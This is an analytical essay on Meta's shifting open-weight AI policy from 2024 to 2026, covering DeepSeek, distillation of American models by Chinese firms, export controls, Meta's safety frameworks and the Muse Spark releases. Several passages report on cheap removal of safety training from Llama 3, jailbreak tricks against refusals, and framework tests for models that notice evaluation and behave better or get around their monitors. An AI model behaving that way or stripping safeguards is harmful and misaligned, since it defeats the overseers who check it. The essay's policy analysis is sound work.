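DeepSeek challenged the hope for an American standard within six months of the letter. In January 2025 the Chinese company released open models that rivaled the most advanced American ones, and said it had trained them at a fraction of the cost. Zuckerberg took this as proof that Meta had been right to publish Llama. He also said DeepSeek had done several novel things "that we're still digesting", some of which he hoped to use in Meta's models.

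Meta benefited from the kind of sharing it had recommended, but it did so because it had something to learn from a Chinese competitor. When two rivals both publish their work, the one that is behind usually learns more, so openness is a good strategy for catching up but may not help a company stay ahead.

DeepSeek had made use of American work too. On 20 January it published a model that Willison (2025) identified as Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* compares it with closed models released in the three months before:

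| Test | DeepSeek's version of Llama | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 51% | 8% | 73% |
| Graduate-level science | 56% | 55% | 77% |

The comparison supports Mowshowitz's fear that Llama would help America's rivals, since DeepSeek turned it into a model far better at mathematics than an Anthropic model from three months earlier. But DeepSeek didn't catch up by using Llama, because the reasoning skill came from R1, which DeepSeek had built on its own base model. DeepSeek also released the improved Llama publicly, so Americans could use it too.

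In the April interview, Zuckerberg said that Llama 4 was roughly comparable to DeepSeek's models on text and cost less, and that DeepSeek had nothing comparable for images and voice. He thought people would generally prefer Llama 4. But according to the OpenRouter figures, developers who wanted an open model increasingly chose Chinese ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three months behind the best closed models when it came out in July 2026.

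The license may have played a small part, though the quality of the models probably mattered more. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek used the MIT license, which is short and permissive and lacks Llama's rules about badges and names. Zuckerberg said that only open-source purists had complained to Meta, and that Meta would reconsider the license if it ever became a reason not to use Llama.

Clegg's forecast that strong open models would spread whatever the United States did has held up well, but Meta's hope that those models would be American has so far not been met. Developers' move away from Llama within two years also supports Patel's doubt about the value of a standard. They could leave Moonshot too, so the popularity of Chinese open models may not give China much lasting power either.

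Zuckerberg's letter also predicted that startups, universities and small businesses would miss out if models were closed. The leading American companies did keep their best models closed, but an American startup can still download Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A defender can fairly reply that he was describing a world with only closed models, which has never existed. But that world would also require Chinese companies to stop publishing their models' weights, which American policy doesn't decide.

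A startup that builds on Kimi K3 depends on a Chinese company for its next model and has to consider the risk of hidden weaknesses in the code. In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg still opposes restricting access to foreign open models. He argues that doing so would leave Americans with worse AI and put more power in fewer hands. He wants American companies to win by making better open models, and says they are held back by restrictions on training data that foreign companies don't face.

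### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a closed model does without access to its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) names DeepSeek and Moonshot among the accused. According to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026), six companies targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Such attacks also aim to understand how a model reasons, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

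The letter discussed espionage but not distillation as a way for China to obtain closed models' capabilities, even though it recommended distillation to Llama's users. RAND had included distillation among 38 methods for stealing model weights earlier that year, although its experts were very unsure how well methods specific to AI would work.

It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to China's progress. DeepSeek's engineering, which Zuckerberg wanted to learn from, suggests that copying was not the only cause.

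Distillation makes closing the weights less effective. If it cuts the time a Chinese company needs to match an American model from eight months to five, the secure company's expected lead in the toy calculation falls by more than a third, from 7.7 months to 4.9, without any further theft. So Zuckerberg was partly right that closing models wouldn't keep their abilities from China, but he was wrong about how China would get them.

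But distillation doesn't make a closed model equivalent to an open one. To distill a closed model, a competitor has to wait until the company offers it to customers, then collect its answers and train on them. The company can ban suspicious accounts and limit how much each customer asks. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks are fairly simple to stop, but that a competitor can also buy records of other people's conversations, which is much harder to prevent. Once a company has published the weights, it can't stop anyone from distilling the model on their own machines.

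The quality of a copy depends on the method. Zuckerberg told Patel that distillation can put perhaps 90 or 95 percent of a large model's intelligence into one a tenth of its size, but he was talking about developers who have the large model's weights. Distillation is presumably harder through a paid service run by a company that watches for copying.

In the August essay Zuckerberg defends distillation on principle, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He thinks the United States can't lead in open models if it forbids its own companies to distill. The position is consistent with the letter, and it would also help Meta, which had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, by allowing it to learn from their models. Whether American companies should be free to distill is a separate question from whether the United States can stop Chinese companies from doing it. Martindale reports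 that China threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

### Chips and a two-month lead

Zuckerberg is much more hopeful about keeping chips from China than about keeping models from it. He told Patel that American export controls on chips were "clearly working in a way". DeepSeek could buy only weakened Nvidia chips, so its engineers had to spend time getting more performance out of them, which American companies didn't need to do. He thought this was why DeepSeek had not yet produced a model that handled images and voice. In the August essay he says the controls have succeeded in slowing foreign labs, and he wants to continue them.

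Publishing models is consistent with restricting chips. By Zuckerberg's reasoning about defenders and criminals, the country with more chips gets more out of the same model. Chips are harder to smuggle than files, and nobody can copy one. If the United States can keep its advantage in computing, it has less to fear from sharing its models.

However, publishing a frontier model partly undoes the export controls on chips. RAND describes a model's weights as the culmination of everything hard about training it, including the computing power, data and improvements in method. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on chips that American rules kept from Chinese companies. Anyone who downloads the model gets the benefit of that training and needs chips only to run or adapt it.

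Zuckerberg now argues in the essay that competitors copy innovations within months, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". To protect that lead, he wants the United States to build power plants and data centers faster.

If two months are worth that much, publishing a frontier model gives up a large advantage. Chinese companies would have the model on the day of its release, without spying or collecting its answers, and a company like Moonshot would need fewer of the chips that export controls are meant to deny it.

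## Which models Meta said it might not release

Three months before the letter, Zuckerberg said Meta might withhold some models, and in 2026 it did. Yet most of his arguments for openness would apply to any model Meta could build, however capable. If defenders are safer when everyone has similar models, and China steals closed models anyway, Meta has little reason to withhold any.

Zuckerberg claimed that Llama 3.1 405B was safe to publish, which testers could check. People who argue about Meta's intentions can easily confuse that claim with a rule or a promise about future models. A rule would set out in advance what would make Meta withhold a model, while a promise would commit Meta to publishing its future models. Someone can accept the claim about Llama 3.1 without knowing Meta's rule, and Meta can publish many models without having promised to publish the next one.

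### What Zuckerberg said before the letter

In the April 2024 interview with Patel, Zuckerberg said he was strongly in favor of open source but added, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He said Meta would not release a model if there were "some qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt it would be irresponsible to release it.

Patel asked what kind of change would make Zuckerberg hesitate to release Llama 4 or Llama 5. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He thought the important question was which behaviors Meta couldn't mitigate once a model showed them. Llama 2 could in principle help someone commit violence, for example, but Meta had worked to prevent that and considered the result acceptable.

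This incomplete rule is hard to apply to open weights. Jeffrey Ladish said that his group, Palisade Research, could remove the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in minutes for 50 cents. Almost any model will pass if Meta counts safety training as mitigation, but even in 2024 Meta had few measures to offer under a stricter rule that counts only those an attacker can't remove.

Patel also asked Meta to say in writing which findings would stop a release, as other AI companies had done, so that the company would be ready and the public would know what to expect. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side" but said Meta was concentrating on harms such as fraud and violence. He guessed that these would remain the main problem for the next generation of models and maybe the one after. Patel replied that Meta was a big company and could handle both.

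Zuckerberg's reluctance has a reasonable defense. He said that it was hard to predict how AI would develop and that nobody should be dogmatic about it. Meta had learned how people misuse social networks by running them, and a list drawn up in 2024 might have banned something harmless and missed something dangerous. Patel agreed that it made sense for Meta to keep its options open.

Zuckerberg also had a commercial condition. Patel asked whether he would publish a model that cost $10 billion to develop if it were totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He explained that Meta publishes infrastructure, such as its server designs, but not products, such as the code for Instagram. If the model itself became more of the product, he said, publishing it would be "a trickier economic calculation".

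Zuckerberg left both conditions out of the July letter. He grants that future models may enable new harms and wants developers to test for them before release, but he doesn't say what test result would stop Meta from releasing a model. Mowshowitz had thought Zuckerberg sounded fairly reasonable, but now believed he was pledging "to plow ahead unless prevented". This reads too much into the letter, because Zuckerberg neither promised to publish every future model nor withdrew what he had told Patel. Mowshowitz was right, though, that Meta had given the public no rule for when it would withhold a model.

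### Why the rule has to come before the release

Because GPT-4o is closed, OpenAI can shut down a harmful version that someone makes by misusing its fine-tuning service. Meta can't do the same with a copy of Llama 3.1 on someone else's computer, which Ladish considered the biggest difference between the two models. Patel and Zuckerberg agreed that Meta should keep the option to change its mind, but it gives up that option once it publishes a model's weights.

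An example with invented numbers shows why this matters more as models improve. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of enabling an unforeseen kind of fraud that would cost victims $1 billion a month. If the model is closed, the company notices and blocks the fraud after two months, so the expected damage is 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million. If the weights are public, the fraud continues for the three years banks take to change their systems, so the expected damage is 2 percent of $36 billion, or $720 million.

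Publishing the weights could still be right if openness brought more than $680 million in extra benefits. The difference hardly matters for a model like Llama 3.1, which has a very small chance of enabling such harm. But it grows in proportion to that chance, which the company has to estimate before publishing.

A published model can also become more capable after its release, as Llama 3.3 70B did when DeepSeek distilled R1 into it. Meta could hardly have tested for this in advance, because R1 wasn't yet public. A cautious rule therefore has to leave a margin for improvements others discover later.

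Zuckerberg believes that China will steal closed models. Mowshowitz argued that if no company can keep its weights secret, withholding a dangerous model won't keep it out of the wrong hands. Anyone who really believed this, he said, would want a way to stop dangerous models before anyone trained them. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, then, Meta needed a rule about which models to build as well as which to publish.

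Mowshowitz did not object to the release of Llama 3.1 405B itself, but he worried about the precedent, and about rhetoric that would make it harder for Meta to stop releasing models later and would pressure its competitors to release theirs too. He wrote that he would have considered the whole thing good for the world if Zuckerberg had "affirmed a reasonable policy going forward", even one with a much higher limit than Mowshowitz would have chosen, but that he was instead "dismayed".

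Andrew Critch was much more positive about the release, though he too expected to oppose a later one. By Mowshowitz's account, Critch stressed the importance of openness and saw a future limit as no reason to object to a good release now. Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg's refusal to name a limit was already doing harm, because people were forming their expectations of Meta in 2024.

Meta's later conduct suggests that Mowshowitz was too pessimistic about its intentions. He saw "every reason to think they intend to keep releasing until stopped from doing so", but after publishing Llama 4, Meta withheld its next model even though no law required it to. Mowshowitz had allowed for this possibility. He wrote that someone who has just published a model has little reason to express doubts, so Zuckerberg might sound like an unwavering advocate until he decided to withhold one.

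### The written limits of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, ten months after the interview, Meta published the kind of document Patel had asked for, its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025). In it, Meta said it was following voluntary safety commitments it had signed in May 2024, two months before the letter.

Meta first lists catastrophes it wants to prevent and then describes "threat scenarios", which are steps that could lead to them. In one, a small group without much skill learns to carry out the complex laboratory work needed for a biological or chemical weapon. In another, an AI system breaks into a company's fully updated and well-defended network by itself. Meta places each frontier model at one of three levels, according to how much it would help with such a scenario. It replaced the document in April 2026 with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the three levels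 but changes what they mean:

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't prevent this. Stop development. | Continuing to develop the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't prevent this. Develop only if the risk is acceptable. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift. Do not release it. | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Release it only with proven safeguards. |
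| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift. Release it. | The model could not substantially contribute. Release it. |

The weakest part of the 2025 version was the phrase "uniquely enable". Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would be unique, so neither would count as critical. Meta also measured uplift against what people could do with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Every strong model a competitor published would therefore make it easier for Meta's next model to pass.

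Under the 2025 framework, senior managers would make the final decision with advice from experts because, Meta wrote, the science of testing was not yet good enough for exact numerical limits on uplift. The framework's limits dealt only with hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta set none for AI that escapes human control, although Patel had asked about a Llama that deceived its makers.

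Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the second version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That version changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations". This apparent loosening is mostly a change of wording, because the 2025 version also allowed Meta to lower a model's risk with safeguards and then release it.

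In other respects the second version is stricter. A model can now count as critical even if other models are equally dangerous. When Meta decides which catastrophes to test for, it considers what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a danger can count as new even if a competitor's model already poses it. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study still lets the comparison group use existing AI models. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers. It now tests whether a model can tell when it is being tested and behave better because of it, and whether it can get around the systems that monitor it.

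The most important change for open weights is that the safeguards have to withstand an attacker who can train the model further. For a closed model, Meta assumes the attacker can only send it requests. Meta says it will train open-weight models on dangerous subjects itself to find out how capable an attacker could make them. OpenAI had done much the same before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, and Mowshowitz had asked Meta for something similar in 2024.

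This assumption makes a large difference for a model at the high level. Meta's example of an acceptable standard is that a closed model should refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40 percent when people use typical tricks to get around its safeguards. Those figures are not very demanding, but with a closed model Meta can also watch for misuse and improve its filters. If Meta published the weights, people could train the model to stop refusing.

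So unless Meta finds safeguards that survive retraining, it can sell access to a model at the high level but can't publish the weights. Meta doesn't state this as a separate rule, but it follows from its written rules. It is also the closest Meta has come to answering Patel's question about what would make it keep a model closed.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Glimmer

Zuckerberg's language had changed by 30 July 2025, when he published a letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that is smarter than people and works for each individual. He wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because such systems carried risks. Nolan took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

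Meta had meanwhile formed a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to rebuild its AI work. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but did not release the weights. Meta said its new methods matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026). According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark was Meta's first model in a year. It led on some tests of health questions and of combining text with images, but lagged in programming and long tasks.

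But Zuckerberg said in a post on the same day that the Muse family would include "new open source models". The post is quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, reached one of Meta's written limits. In its evaluation report of 9 July 2026, Meta (2026) rated the model's risk as high before safeguards, though not for loss of control. It concluded that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and it released the model without publishing the weights.

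Muse Spark 1.2 followed in August, and DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* confirmed that its weights were closed too. But in the essay Meta published on 10 August, Zuckerberg wrote that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon." Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* reported that Meta was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would publish the weights of "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

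Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and can run on a single graphics chip. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license without Llama's naming rules or limits on large companies. Meta had therefore loosened its license terms while becoming less willing to release its best models. In 2024, Mowshowitz had objected to unlimited releases of frontier models but not to Llama 3.1 70B, and Muse Glimmer fits that position fairly well.

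The promise about Muse Spark 1.2 went much further because it concerned one of Meta's main models. By 26 August, Meta's developer site was advertising a successor, Muse Spark 1.3. It is unclear whether Meta has since published the promised weights for Muse Spark 1.2, or whether Muse Wonder, the more capable model it introduced in October, is open-weight. Meta had not regained the lead among American open models by early December, when Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo first.

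### Who can stop a release

Under the April 2026 framework, Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, who reports to the chief AI officer, decide which level a model belongs to. Either can approve a release or demand more tests. Meta's board of directors has only general oversight of whether the company follows the rules.

In the August essay, Zuckerberg gives the board a larger role. It will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He writes that it would not be good for him, Meta or the world if he or anyone else were the "sole decision-maker" on how people get superintelligence. He encourages other AI companies to do something similar, since their chief executives also have great power over releases.

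This improves on 2024, when Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would assess each model itself. Directors who have approved written criteria can cite them when a manager wants to release a model that doesn't meet them. The directors are also less involved in competing with OpenAI and Google than the staff who built the model.

But Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. He acknowledges in the essay that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". The directors will also rely largely on Meta's employees to tell them what a model can do. Zuckerberg does not say what the criteria are, whether they are stricter for open weights, or what happens if the board finds that a release does not meet them.

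The timing of the board's review matters most for open weights. If the board finds a problem a month after release, Meta can withdraw a closed model, but for an open one the board can only recommend changes to future releases. Zuckerberg's wording allows the review to happen before or after release, so the board can't provide a reliable check on open releases unless its criteria require approval beforehand.

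Some critics would still not be satisfied. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants governments to arrange a pause in the development of advanced AI. A board that reviews finished models can't provide that. Meta's framework allows the company to halt development at the critical level, but its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk decide when a model has reached that level.

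### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

In July 2025, Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason for caution, and Meta's tests of Muse Spark 1.1 provide some support for it. They put the model at a level where, under Meta's framework, the company could not responsibly publish the weights without safeguards that survive retraining.

However, that finding came three months after Meta had closed the original Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the original's remaining risk acceptable within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Meta controls that assistant and can filter what it writes, so the judgment doesn't show whether an open release would have been safe.

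Zuckerberg doesn't emphasize safety in his own August account either. He says Meta is returning to open models because Meta Superintelligence Labs is now "up and running", which is an organizational reason. He doesn't say that Meta had found Muse Spark too dangerous to publish. He told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". In the essay, he writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Someone with these views would probably want strong evidence of danger before withholding a model for safety reasons.

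Competition fits the timing better. Llama 4 had disappointed people, and Meta had spent nine months developing methods that it said were far more efficient. Anyone with Muse Spark's weights could have distilled the model as much as they liked. Zuckerberg now considers even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which gives Meta a good reason to keep its newest model to itself for at least that long.

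He had also told Patel that publishing would be harder to justify if the model became the product, and by 2026 it largely had. Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.2 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. DataNorth describes a second plan, at 10 cents for input and 20 cents for output, for customers who let Meta train future models on their requests and the model's answers. A discount that large suggests Meta wants the data at least as much as the money. If Meta published the weights, other companies could host the model, and Meta would lose some of that revenue and data.

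Revenue alone is a weaker explanation, because Meta was selling access cheaply. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that when Meta undercut its competitors with Muse Spark 1.1, Zuckerberg said its competitors' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". Meta can pay for its models with advertising revenue, so its low prices put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, much as its free Llama models had in 2024.

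Constellation Research saw the return to open weights similarly. Businesses were worried about the rising cost of using AI and wanted more control over their models, and Meta could give them models without needing the revenue. If Meta publishes Muse Spark 1.2 after moving its paying customers to version 1.3, it will serve both purposes by selling its newest model and giving away the previous one.

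Competition and wanting to build a product therefore explain more of Meta's decisions than safety does, though safety may have become an obstacle with Muse Spark 1.1. The promised release of Muse Spark 1.2 would be a good test of how large that obstacle is. In its framework, Meta commits to updating its safety report when opening a closed model materially changes the risk. For Muse Spark 1.2, Meta would have to explain why the successor to a model at the high level is safe to give to people who can retrain it.
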